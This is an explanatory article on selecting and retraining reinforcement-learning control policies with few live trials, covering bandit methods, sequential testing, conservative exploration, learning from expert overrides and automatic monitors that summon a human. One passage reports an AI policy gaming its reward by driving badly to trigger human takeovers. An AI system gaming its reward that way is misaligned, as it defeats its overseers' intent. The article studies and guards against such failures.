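Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with live driving, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The lower figure doesn't mean collisions are unimportant, because all eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding them, which leaves little variation to measure a correlation with. A formula with only collisions, staying on the road and progress also reaches a correlation of 0.90, as does the sum of the last two. Eight systems are too few to show which formula is best.

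There are also too few systems to measure the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, and another run of the same system can differ by about 5 points. That is more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, but less than the 7-point gap between Hydra-NeXt and SafeDrive. The systems also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, and the comparison includes only systems whose developers published results on both tests.

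The engineer's five policies are more alike than these driving systems, which might make them easier to compare offline. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which errors on recorded data and failures in simulation followed a common pattern as one family of models grew, but the pattern did not hold across different designs. Policies that differ only in λ are in some sense one family, but changing λ isn't the same as enlarging a model. Li and colleagues could have tested whether such policies can be compared offline by counting each policy's departures on the recorded states and comparing the results with the live counts, but they published only the live counts.

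Much of the 0.90 correlation comes from distinguishing weak systems from strong ones. Among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation falls to 0.6, and the top-ranked system drives 6 points worse than the best. An engineer with a similarly good estimate could reasonably drop her weakest candidates, but she would still need live trials to choose among the rest.

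## Choosing a policy with few live trials

After using offline estimates to remove the weakest candidates, the engineer has to try the rest on real traffic. If an episode is one morning, a hundred trials take about five months of working days. She wants to find a good policy quickly and run poor ones on as few mornings as possible.

Li and colleagues treat the choice of policy as a **multi-armed bandit** problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each candidate policy is a machine, each episode is one play, and the payout is the online score for that episode. Scores vary between episodes, so a short run of high scores is weak evidence that a policy is good.

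The usual measure of success is **regret**, the total score lost by not deploying the best candidate from the start. If S* is the expected score of the best candidate and S_k that of the policy deployed in trial k, the regret after K trials is

$$\text{regret}_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(S^\star-S_k\right)$$

Each trial's regret is the best model's score minus the score of the model tried. Li and colleagues reverse the subtraction, so their regret is negative. On HalfCheetah, Model 3 has the best score, 0.92. One trial of Model 2 adds 0.02 to the regret, and one trial of Model 1 adds 0.45. Picking a model at random each time adds an average of 0.13 per trial, or 13 over 100 trials.

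### The upper confidence bound rule

Li and colleagues choose the policy for each trial with an **upper confidence bound** (UCB) rule. It first deploys every candidate once. From then on, it calculates

$$\hat S_i+\beta\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}}$$

for each candidate i and deploys the one with the highest total. Ŝ_i is the candidate's average score so far, n_i is the number of times it has run, and β sets the size of the bonus. A candidate can therefore win a trial because it has done well or because it has hardly run. Each trial of a candidate shrinks its bonus, so a poor candidate soon loses its advantage.

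The five HalfCheetah scores show how this works. Suppose that every episode returns exactly the model's average score, and that β is 1, the value Li and colleagues used. After one trial each, Model 3 leads with 0.92 + 1, or 1.92. A second trial reduces its total to 0.92 + 0.71, or 1.63, and Models 2, 4 and 5 get their second trials next. Models 3, 2 and 4 then take two more turns each. These are the totals after 15 trials:

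| Policy | Average score | Trials so far | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.470 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.400 |
| Model 3 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.420 |
| Model 4 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.400 |
| Model 5 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.467 |

Model 1 has the highest total, so the rule deploys it again at trial 16, even though it departed from the expert on 559 of 1,000 steps in its first trial. It runs once more at trial 53. After 100 trials, Models 1 to 5 have run 3, 27, 34, 27 and 9 times, and the regret is 3.9, less than a third of what it would be with random choice.

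Model 1 is run again because β is large compared with the differences between the scores. Without noise, it would have run only once with any β below 0.45. But a small β is risky when scores vary. Suppose β is 0.05 and Model 3 happens to score 0.82 in its first episode. Its total stays at 0.87 until it runs again, which never happens if Model 2's average stays near 0.90. Textbook versions of UCB avoid this with a bonus that also grows slowly with the total number of trials, so that every candidate is eventually run again.

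Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, with a suitable β, gives a bound on regret that grows roughly as √(NK) for N candidates and K trials. Quadrupling the trials doubles this bound, so the bound on average regret per trial halves. The bound also grows with the number of candidates, which is a reason to drop weak ones before the trials.

### Results after about 100 trials

Li and colleagues applied the rule to their five candidates for each task, with five random seeds. They report that it came close to the best possible score within about 100 trials. The table gives the average score over the last ten trials.

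| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Highest Q-value | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Random choice | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Best candidate (oracle) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

UCB is at least as good as both alternatives on every task, and far better on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, its last ten trials averaged a return of 8,308 with 72 departures, which matches none of the five models. Model 3 has only 59 departures, so the rule was probably still switching between Model 3 and its close rivals. (The published oracle for the traffic lights pairs Model 4's return and departures with Model 5's score.)

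The comparison omits an obvious alternative, testing every candidate equally often and then keeping the best. Li and colleagues used exactly 100 episodes, twenty per model, to measure the five HalfCheetah models in the first place. A much shorter test would also do well here. Testing each model for four episodes produces a regret of 2.6. If the builder then deploys the apparent winner for the other 80 trials, the regret stays at 2.6 if the winner is Model 3 and rises to 4.2 if it is Model 2 or 4. UCB's regret of 3.9 is within that range. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) likewise found that choosing candidates uniformly at random for live testing can compete with choosing them by offline estimates, especially when few live trials are available. It also found that the preferred selection method changes with the number of trials.

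### Low regret doesn't identify the best policy

A builder who wants to install one policy permanently aims to minimise **simple regret**, the difference between the best candidate's expected score and that of the policy finally chosen. Scores during the trials don't count towards it.

The two aims conflict. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the lower a method keeps its regret during testing, the higher the lowest simple regret it can guarantee. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the limit as

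$$\text{simple regret}\;\ge\;e^{-C\,\times\,\text{regret}}$$

for some positive constant C. A method with low regret rarely tries the runners-up, so it learns little about whether they are really worse. Testing all candidates equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially as the trials increase. However, *Pure Exploration* also shows that methods with low regret can choose better when the number of trials is small or moderate.

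How many episodes would it take to show that Model 3, at 0.92, is better than Model 2, at 0.90? Assume that each model's score has a standard deviation σ of 0.05 between episodes. For a two-sided test with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, the number of episodes per model is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times0.05^2\times2.8^2}{0.02^2}=98$$

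Testing each of two policies for 98 mornings at the junction would take most of a year. Telling 0.92 from 0.76 takes only about two episodes per model, because the number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.05 between episodes may be too high. When Li and colleagues deployed the policy with the highest Q-value on HalfCheetah, the ten-episode averages had a standard deviation of 0.01 across the five seeds. This suggests a standard deviation of about 0.03 between single episodes, which would reduce the test to about 35 episodes per model. In a simulator, the builder can also run both models from the same starting states. If this gives their scores a correlation of 0.8, the number of episodes needed per model at the assumed 0.05 falls by 80%, from 98 to about 20.

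With a standard deviation of 0.05, Model 3 would have a higher average than Model 2 about 94% of the time after the 34 and 27 trials in the UCB example, but the difference would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. A builder using UCB would therefore probably choose the right model, but without strong evidence for the choice.

This evidence may not be worth collecting. Choosing Model 2 by mistake loses 0.02 per episode, equivalent to about 170 units of return or 8.5 metres of running. Model 2 would be the better choice if the penalty for a departure were below 6.1 units of return, so asking the operator how large that penalty should be may be more useful than running another hundred episodes. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) makes a similar case for judging a method by simple regret. The chance of naming the wrong winner depends on the smallest difference between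 candidates, which usually means little until the number of trials is very large.

If the builder does want the best policy, a method called Successive Rejects uses the trials more efficiently than equal testing. It works in phases and drops the candidate with the lowest average after each one, so five candidates need four phases. Its expected error depends on

$$H=\sum_{i\ne i^\star}\frac{1}{(S^\star-S_i)^2}$$

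where i* is the best candidate. For HalfCheetah, H is about 5,044, and Models 2 and 4 account for 5,000 of it. Nearly all the difficulty comes from those two models, so it makes sense to reject the other two early and spend the remaining trials on the close comparison.

### Stopping a comparison early

The figure of 98 episodes applies only if the builder fixes the number in advance and analyses the results once. In practice, people look at results as they come in and may add trials if the difference isn't yet significant, which invalidates the test. If two policies are equally good and the builder tests for a difference at the 5% significance level at five evenly spaced points, at least one test will wrongly show a difference about 14% of the time.

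A sequential test allows repeated checks by dividing the permitted error among them. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for comparing two robot policies. The evaluator sets the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, STEP uses each policy's success count and the number of trials so far to determine whether to declare one policy better or run another pair. If the evidence is still weak when the trials run out, the test ends without a decision.

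The researchers calculated STEP's decision boundaries so that the total error stays below the chosen rate whatever the true success rates are. The test stops early when the difference between policies is clear and uses more of the available trials when it is small. In their experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential tests, with the largest reduction on the hardest comparisons.

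STEP works only with outcomes of success or failure. A builder could define success as an episode with a return above 8,000 and fewer than 100 departures, but this would treat 99 departures the same as none. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to finer measures, such as how much of a task a robot completes. Its tests could each use up to 1,000 samples, but on average they stopped well before that limit.

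Comparing all five HalfCheetah models takes ten pairwise tests. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the builder can allow each test an error rate of 0.5% (a Bonferroni correction). A fixed-size test between Models 2 and 3 would then need about 166 episodes per model instead of 98. An ordinary significance test is unreliable on data from UCB, because UCB uses early results to decide which policies get more trials.

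### Keeping a floor under the trials

None of these methods limits the harm from a single trial. When UCB deploys Model 1 at trial 16, regret rises by only 0.45, but the robot makes 559 moves that the expert rejects. If each such move has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking a leg, the chance of at least one break in that trial is 67%, compared with 11% in a trial of Model 3.

Li and colleagues argue that UCB is safer than ordinary exploration because it tries only trained policies. It is safer than taking random actions, but one of their Hopper candidates has a return of 39, which probably means the robot falls over at once. The builder can override dangerous actions during the trials, although the result then measures the policy and the expert together. A simple precaution is to drop any candidate that exceeds a limit on departures from expert behaviour in its first episode.

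Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, propose a limit on the total loss. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The company already has a version that works, the baseline. If S₀ is the baseline's expected score and p is the share the operator is prepared to lose, the budget after t trials is

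$$Z_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}S_k-(1-p)\,t\,S_0$$

and it must never be negative. Running the baseline adds pS₀ to the budget, and running a poor candidate reduces it.

Conservative UCB first finds the candidate that UCB would deploy. It then calculates the lowest plausible budget after that trial, using a lower confidence bound for each policy's score. It deploys the candidate if this budget is zero or more, and the baseline otherwise.

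Suppose the existing controller, used as the baseline, scores 0.80 and the operator accepts a loss of 10%, so the floor rises by 0.72 per trial. Each baseline episode adds 0.08 to the budget. An untried candidate might score 0, so the algorithm first runs the baseline nine times to build up a budget of 0.72. If the candidate's first episode shows that it scores at least 0.72, the budget stays large enough to try another policy immediately. If the episode shows only that the candidate scores at least 0.27, the algorithm needs six more baseline episodes first.

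A simpler method, BudgetFirst, first runs the baseline until it has saved enough to cover all possible later losses. Wu and colleagues prove that this multiplies the regret, while Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount. They also prove that some added regret is unavoidable. But *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) finds that conservative versions of UCB often run the baseline for a very long time before they explore. The online score lengthens this period because it can be negative. A robot that goes nowhere and departs at every step scores about −1, and the builder in the example would need 22 baseline episodes to cover that possibility.

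The floor applies to expected scores, so bad luck can still push the actual total below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets the floor on observed rewards instead. For reinforcement learning, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that nobody can guarantee the learner's actual rewards will always keep up with the baseline's, because even the best policy may have an unlucky run.

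More importantly for a robot, the saved budget can all be used up in one terrible episode. Nine good runs allow a complete failure in the tenth, which is acceptable for website revenue but not when the failure breaks a leg. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter floor, requiring the expected reward in every round to be at least a set share of the baseline's. This is practical there because the reward is a linear function of the action's features, so results from one action also give information about others. If the builder knows nothing about how five separate policies are related, no untried policy could pass such a test.

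### Collecting data with a different policy

The builder can estimate a policy's score by running a different policy and correcting for the difference with importance weights, as in off-policy evaluation. A well-chosen sampling policy makes the estimate more precise, but it may also take more dangerous actions. The SCOPE method in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) addresses this by looking for the sampling policy with the lowest variance whose expected cost is at most 1 + ε times that of the policy under test.

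Suppose a policy makes one decision, choosing action A or B with equal probability. A earns 9 and B earns 1, so the true average is 5 and the variance of one sample is 16. Choosing A 90% of the time would remove the variance, because a sample of A would count as 9 × 0.5/0.9 = 5 and a sample of B as 1 × 0.5/0.1 = 5.

But suppose A has a safety cost of 1 and B a cost of 0.2. Choosing A 90% of the time raises the expected cost from 0.60 to 0.92. If ε is 0.2, the cost may rise only to 0.72, so the builder can choose A at most 65% of the time. The variance still falls from 16 to 6.9. If ε is 0, the builder can't choose A more often than the original policy does, so they gain nothing in this example.

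With more actions and longer episodes, it is often possible to reduce both. Chen and colleagues set ε to 0 and compared SCOPE with running the policy itself on five simulated robot tasks. SCOPE reached the same accuracy with 25% to 58% less total cost. In a grid world, an earlier method that ignored safety gave slightly more precise estimates per episode than SCOPE. However, its cost per episode was about 60% higher than the original policy's, while SCOPE's was about 15% lower.

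SCOPE learns the sampling policy from recorded data, and Chen and colleagues recommend running the original policy if there are too few records. The limit applies to average cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. SCOPE also helps only with policies that choose at random between actions, so it would do little or nothing for the policies Li and colleagues consider, which always take the same action in a given state.

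### Using the trials to improve the policies

Live trials also produce new training data, so a builder can use a limited number of live steps either to measure policies or to fine-tune them by continuing their training on that data. Fine-tuning may make a mediocre candidate better than the current best, but it may also make a good one worse.

*Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) uses environment steps only to evaluate policies. It starts from offline estimates and assumes that policies that act alike have similar values, so one trial gives information about several candidates. It improves on the offline estimates after only a few trials and is particularly useful when there are more candidates than trials.

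Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine selection with fine-tuning in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 16 candidate policies for each of 16 datasets from four simulated robots, using four training methods with four settings each. Each round took 20,000 live steps, half to fine-tune one candidate and half to measure the result. A budget of 160,000 steps allowed eight rounds, so at least half of the candidates never got a round.

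The method uses offline estimates to choose which candidates to try first. After each round, a statistical model uses the candidate's past results to simulate 100 possible futures. The candidate's upper bound is the 95th percentile of its predicted return, taken at the best point within the remaining budget. The method continues with that candidate until another has a higher bound.

The table gives the average return over four seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy obtainable with hindsight scores 100.

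| Method | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest offline estimate, no fine-tuning | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that policy with all the steps | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all 16 equally and keep the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Best untuned candidate (known only with hindsight) | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Adaptive selection and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Some scores fall with the larger budget because more fine-tuning raises the return that counts as 100. Without fine-tuning, equal testing did almost as well as possible, even though each candidate got only 10,000 steps, or about ten full episodes. More than half of the adaptive method's lead over equal testing at the smaller budget came from one dataset, recorded from a hopping robot moving at random. All 16 candidates did poorly on it, and fine-tuning raised the score from 3.8 to 62.1. On the walking robot's best dataset, equal testing scored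 100 and the adaptive method scored 97.5. Fine-tuning the policy with the highest offline estimate lowered its score on that dataset from 22.7 to 6.1.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), a follow-up by three of the researchers, covers 23 datasets, including mazes and robot arms. It again uses 16 candidates and four seeds, but each round takes only 5,000 steps, including 1,000 for measurement. The method fits a straight line to each candidate's latest results to predict its next few. It then fine-tunes the candidate whose predicted return is closest to the best result so far, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. For example, if the best result is 80, the method chooses a candidate predicted to reach 70 with an uncertainty of 8 over one predicted to reach 76 with an uncertainty of 2, because the first is 10/8 = 1.25 units away and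 the second is 4/2 = 2 units away.

| Method | 750,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best untuned candidate | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one random candidate | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tune all 16 equally | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Active selection and fine-tuning | 76.6 | 82.3 |

The untuned candidates were much weaker in these tasks, so fine-tuning mattered more than selection. The method did worst on Ant, a four-legged robot, and Swimmer, averaging 53.6 and 64.6 respectively with the larger budget. Candidates for these robots often go a long time without improving, and the method can use up its steps trying one after another. On the Ant dataset from an expert policy, with 750,000 steps, the method scored 37.9, while fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate scored 46.0.

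Both papers measure return alone. An online score would also need the expert's answer at every measured step, or 80,000 answers for the eight rounds in the first paper. The follow-up starts each task from one fixed state, so a single episode gives a fairly reliable measurement. Traffic at the junction differs every morning, so the engineer would need several mornings to tell whether a round of fine-tuning had helped.

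## Retraining the policy on the expert's corrections

Live selection can find the best of the engineer's five policies but can't produce a better one. If all five are mediocre, or she has only one, the remaining option is to change the policy. Li and colleagues do this by letting the expert override the policy and then retraining it on the overrides.

### One episode with overrides

In Algorithm 2, the policy proposes an action at each step. If the proposal is within the tolerance of the expert's action (or, at the junction, is the same phase), the system carries it out. Otherwise, the system carries out the expert's action and logs the state, the expert's action, the reward that followed and the next state. At the end of the episode, the system retrains the policy on the log, empties the log and starts the next episode.

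The log therefore contains only disagreements. Li and colleagues restrict it this way because live systems have to decide in real time, and a log of every step would make retraining slow. The expert still has to choose an action at every step, so the restriction doesn't save her any time.

### Two losses

For robots, retraining first updates the critic. It moves Q(s, a), where a is the expert's action, towards the reward plus the discounted value of what the policy would do next. The actor then changes to maximise

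$$\sum_{s}Q(s,\pi(s))-\sum_{(s,a)}\left\|\pi(s)-a\right\|^2$$

over the logged states. The first sum favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second favours actions close to the expert's.

Suppose again that the policy sends 0.8 to the knee and the expert sends 0.2. If the critic's value rises by 0.4 for each unit of command, the best compromise is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4, which differs from the expert's command by 0.2 and is within the tolerance of 0.3. If the value rises by 1 per unit, the best compromise is 0.7, which differs by 0.5, so the policy will depart again in the same state.

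The result depends on the scale of the rewards, because the formula has no coefficient to balance the two sums. A policy on HalfCheetah earns a reward of roughly 8 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its Q-values would be in the hundreds, and even a slight slope in them could outweigh the imitation term. *Q-OIL* trains its actor on a similar sum but gives imitation a weight of about 0.1, on tasks where Q-values don't go much above 1.

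At the junction there is no separate actor, so the Q-function itself has to change. Li and colleagues add a margin loss to the usual Q-learning error, following an earlier method called deep Q-learning from demonstrations:

$$\max_{a'}\left[Q(s,a')+\ell(a,a')\right]-Q(s,a)$$

Here a is the phase the engineer chose, and ℓ is 0 for that phase and 1 for every other. Suppose the program values north–south green at 10.5 and west–east at 10, and she overrides it with west–east. The loss is (10.5 + 1) − 10, or 1.5. Training raises the value of her phase and lowers that of the highest-valued alternative. When west–east reaches 10.6 and north–south falls to 9.9, the program picks west–east, but the loss is still (9.9 + 1) − 10.6, or 0.3. It reaches zero only when her phase leads by a full unit, so that a small later error in the estimates won't reverse the choice.

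The margin loss directly lowers the value of the rejected phase. The robots' critic never trains on the rejected command, so if the critic overrates that command, only the imitation term moves the actor away from it.

### Fewer departures, similar return

Li and colleagues retrained one policy per task, for up to 200 episodes. The table gives averages over the last ten.

| Task | Return before | Return after | Departures before | Departures after |
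|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,362 | 7,353 | 93 | 67 |
| Hopper | 3,368 | 3,374 | 264 | 81 |
| Walker2d | 3,787 | 3,843 | 253 | 118 |
| Traffic lights | 906 | 928 | 457 | 147 |

Retraining cuts departures from expert behaviour by 69% on Hopper and hardly changes the return. The traffic program improves on both measures, so the improvement doesn't depend on how they are weighted (the published traffic scores use inconsistent weights). The retrained policies score 0.88 on Hopper and 0.84 on Walker2d, compared with 0.77 and 0.70 for the best of the five original candidates.

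HalfCheetah's score improves least, from 0.76 to 0.80. Selecting Model 3 instead would have given 0.92. The policy already departed from the expert on only 93 steps, yet it earned about 1,400 units less than Model 2. Much of that loss probably comes from small deviations inside the tolerance, which Algorithm 2 never logs.

Li and colleagues write that they retrained the worst-performing model on each task, but the starting scores they report don't match the lowest scores in their appendix. Model 1 scores lowest there on all four tasks, at 0.47, 0.00, 0.21 and 0.01, while the retrained policies started at 0.76, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.45. The starting figures for traffic are exactly those of Model 3, and those for HalfCheetah are close to those of Model 5, which has the lowest return on that task. The other two match no model closely. The experiments therefore show that retraining can improve a passable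 policy, but not whether it could rescue a very poor one, such as the hopper that falls over at once.

### What an override does to the measurement

The online score describes a policy acting alone, but under Algorithm 2 the expert takes some of the actions, so part of the return comes from her choices. If overrides were on in the Hopper runs and episodes ran to full length, the expert took about a quarter of the actions before retraining and 8% afterwards.

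Overrides also change the number of departures, because an override alters the states that follow. The program with 20 departures in recorded states had about 120 in live use without overrides. With overrides on, the queues never grow, and the log contains about 20 departures.

The error can also go the other way. Hopper's Model 1 has only 22 departures because it probably falls within 39 steps. An expert who corrected every departure might keep it upright for all 1,000 steps. At the same rate of disagreement, the number of departures would rise to about 560, and the return would look respectable.

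Li and colleagues do not make clear whether their tables show runs with or without expert overrides. Algorithm 2 has overrides in every episode, but in the appendix they say only that the results are averages over the last ten iterations. On all three robots, the figures before retraining look like Model 5's with a slightly higher return and fewer departures, as one would expect if the expert were helping. But the traffic figures match those of the unassisted Model 3 exactly, which would be a strange coincidence if the expert had replaced 457 of its decisions.

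A builder can avoid the ambiguity by reporting two sets of runs:

| | Overrides on | Overrides off |
|---|---|---|
| Who earns the return | Policy and expert together | Policy alone |
| What the count measures | The expert's workload | Departures in states the policy reaches itself |
| What the result is for | Judging the supervised system | Calculating the online score |

The policy should stay fixed during the second set, since Algorithm 2 otherwise changes it after every episode. Running ten unassisted episodes after every fifty retraining episodes would show whether the policy itself is improving or only performs well with the expert's help. If unassisted runs are too dangerous on the real system, they can be done in a simulator.

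Overrides also limit what the policy can learn. Because the expert steps in at the first departure, the training data contain hardly any states that result from several mistakes in a row. A policy that later runs alone may reach such states without having been trained on corrections for them.

### From DAgger to proxy values

Ross and colleagues presented DAgger in 2011 to solve that problem. In each round, the learner acts for at least part of the time, the expert labels every state visited, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe an early version in which either the learner or the expert is randomly given control at each step. They consider this unrealistic with a real person, and later methods let the person decide when to take over.

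Algorithm 2 keeps much less data than DAgger. After 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, DAgger would retrain on 100,000 labelled states. Algorithm 2 would retrain the hopper policy on about 81 and then delete them. As the policy improves, each round has fewer examples, and retraining includes no corrections from earlier rounds to help the policy retain them.

Results from simulated driving suggest that this matters. Peng and colleagues describe a policy that kept forgetting how to accelerate from a standstill, although its supervisor had shown it several times, because those few seconds were rare in the data. To address this, they keep all the data and draw half of each training batch from the steps under human control. In the CARLA driving simulator, the success rate was 73% with this arrangement, 33% without it, and also 33% when they discarded the steps at which nobody had intervened, as Algorithm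 2 does. The ablations seem to be single runs, so the exact figures mean little, but the drops are large.

HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization, 2022) had already made a lower need for takeovers part of the aim of training. It stores human and machine steps together and samples them uniformly, so the human ones become a small minority as takeovers get rarer. Peng and colleagues developed their own method, Proxy Value Propagation, partly in response. It uses no reward from the task. At each step where the person takes over, training minimises

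$$\left(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-1\right)^2+\left(Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})+1\right)^2$$

so the person's action moves towards a value of 1 and the rejected one towards −1. Ordinary Q-learning with all rewards set to zero then spreads these values to earlier steps. If the engineer's phase is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the unchallenged decision that led to that state moves towards 0.99, and the one before it towards 0.98.

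Peng and colleagues tried a simpler method, giving the policy a reward of 1 whenever the person acted. The policy learned to drive badly all the time, because bad driving made the person take over and so earned the reward. *Q-OIL* also adds a bonus for human actions, but it prevents this problem by using two critics. One learns only the task reward. The other adds the bonus to the current step and takes the value of the next state from the first critic, so the bonus can't raise the value of the mistake that caused the takeover. With a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew.

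Setting the bonus to zero turns *Q-OIL* into plain reinforcement learning plus imitation of corrections, which is close to what Li and colleagues do for robots. In a test with two robot arms, that combination failed in all 30 attempts to put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag, while *Q-OIL* succeeded in half of its attempts. On a pouring task with ten attempts each, the combination succeeded three times and *Q-OIL* seven times.

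In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, a policy was trained with Proxy Value Propagation for 40,000 steps, and a person took control for 37% of them. The policy then reached its destination without help in 86% of test episodes on unfamiliar roads, compared with 14% for HACO and 5% for Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed a million steps to reach 70%. The Proxy Value Propagation policy reached its destination more often than the ordinary learner but also crashed more, at 0.90 times per test episode compared with 0.47. A human driver crashed 0.39 times per episode.

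### Letting a monitor call the person

All these methods need someone to watch the whole time. Two recent robot systems replace the watching with an automatic monitor.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares a robot's planned movements with those recorded at similar-looking moments in successful runs. It rejects a proposal if the camera images don't resemble any moment in those runs closely enough, or if the planned movements differ too much from the recorded ones. After two rejections in a row, the operator gets control. The policy continues to make proposals in the background and regains control after two acceptances in a row. The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations per task that the policy never trained on, and they are stricter for returning control to the policy than for letting it keep control.

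Tang and Zhi tested this with two robot arms on seven real tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box. They measured success in 25 unassisted runs per task.

| Training | Mean success | Extra human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Two rounds, operator decides when to switch | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Two rounds, automatic switching | 80.0% | 123 s |

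The last two rows differ by 20 successes in 175 runs, which is more than chance variation between runs would usually produce. But each policy comes from one training process, and manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks. The times also exclude the time spent watching during manual switching, so they understate the advantage of a monitor.

They also tested a rival monitor, adapted from LazyDAgger, that hands control to the operator when the policy's action differs too much from the operator's. It caught only four of ten failures caused by moving a box, and it interrupted eight of ten runs in which nothing was wrong. After a takeover it never gave control back correctly, because the two sets of actions still differed while the operator was repairing the mistake. Algorithm 2 makes a new decision at each step, so it can't get stuck this way, but with a human expert it could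 override many harmless differences.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole run so far with each expert demonstration and calls an operator when the run is too far from even the closest one. It sets the threshold using successful runs. Before the correction, the robot can move back to an earlier point while the operator restores the scene, which helps if a mug has fallen over, for example. Nobody has to watch the robots, so several can share an operator. Three robots produced more than twice as much correction data in 20 minutes as one did.

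Over three rounds on four real tasks, the success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points. The abstract's "more than 4× increase in success rate" means that this gain was more than four times that of an earlier method, Sirius, not that the success rate quadrupled. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But it also had more room to fall, because it started higher due to the additional human work of moving the robot back.

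The monitor also makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues report an accuracy of nearly 95% across the four tasks, but it missed 22% of the failed runs in a separate comparison on hanging up a mug. It can raise a false alarm when the robot is merely slow, and it sometimes detects an early failure late.

### What a falling intervention rate shows

Peng and colleagues treat a lack of intervention as a sign that the policy is doing what the person wants. That is reasonable only if the person would have stepped in otherwise. Their own analysis shows how much depends on this. Let κ be the share of steps at which the policy's action is undesired and the supervisor lets it pass, ε the chance that the supervisor's own action is undesired, and ψ the intervention rate. An undesired action can happen only in one of these two ways, so at each step its probability is at most κ + εψ. Adding up the steps with discount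 factor γ gives

$$\text{discounted number of undesired actions}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa+\varepsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

The intervention rate appears only in the smaller term, where ε multiplies it. Suppose ε is 2%, γ is 0.99, and the engineer's interventions fall from 19% of steps to about 5%. The table lists two possible reasons for this drop.

| | At first | Later: better policy | Later: tired supervisor |
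|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired proposals | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of them she catches | 95% | 95% | 25% |
| Intervention rate ψ | 19% | 4.75% | 5% |
| Missed, κ | 1% | 0.25% | 15% |
| Upper limit on undesired actions | 1.4 | 0.35 | 15.1 |

The intervention log looks almost the same in both cases, but the limit on undesired actions differs by a factor of more than 40. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a related bound on failures for their extension of Proxy Value Propagation. This bound depends on the two human error rates but not on the intervention rate.

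Fatigue is a realistic worry. Peng and colleagues assume an attentive supervisor, and they kept each session under an hour, with at least three hours of rest after each. They also removed random variation from the policy's actions because people found jittery driving exhausting to monitor. An engineer on an eight-hour shift has none of these protections. Li and colleagues used a program as the expert, which doesn't get tired, so inattention can't explain their results, although the overrides themselves might.

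Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic monitor either, but in both robot systems the researchers recalibrate the monitor's threshold each round, so the new threshold may cause part of any change in the intervention rate. They could separate this effect from the effect of retraining by running the old and new policies under the same threshold.

When the supervisor is human, the most direct evidence comes from the steps at which she did not intervene. A second engineer can review 100 of these steps, chosen at random. In the table's example, the reviewer would find about 16 undesired actions if the supervisor was tired, and probably none if the policy had improved.

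The builder can also test the supervisor's attention in a simulator by planting ten obvious mistakes. An attentive engineer would catch nine or ten, and the tired one would catch two or three. But the planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because a supervisor may notice a light stuck on red for ten minutes and still overlook one that changes slightly too late.

Finally, the builder can put the original policy back for a simulated session without telling her. If she again intervenes on about 19% of steps, her standards and attention haven't changed, and the lower rate with the new policy is real. If she intervenes on only 5%, her supervision has changed, perhaps because she is tired or because she has grown used to the program's habits and stopped objecting to them. Asking her to label a few of the old departures again, with no time pressure, would show which.
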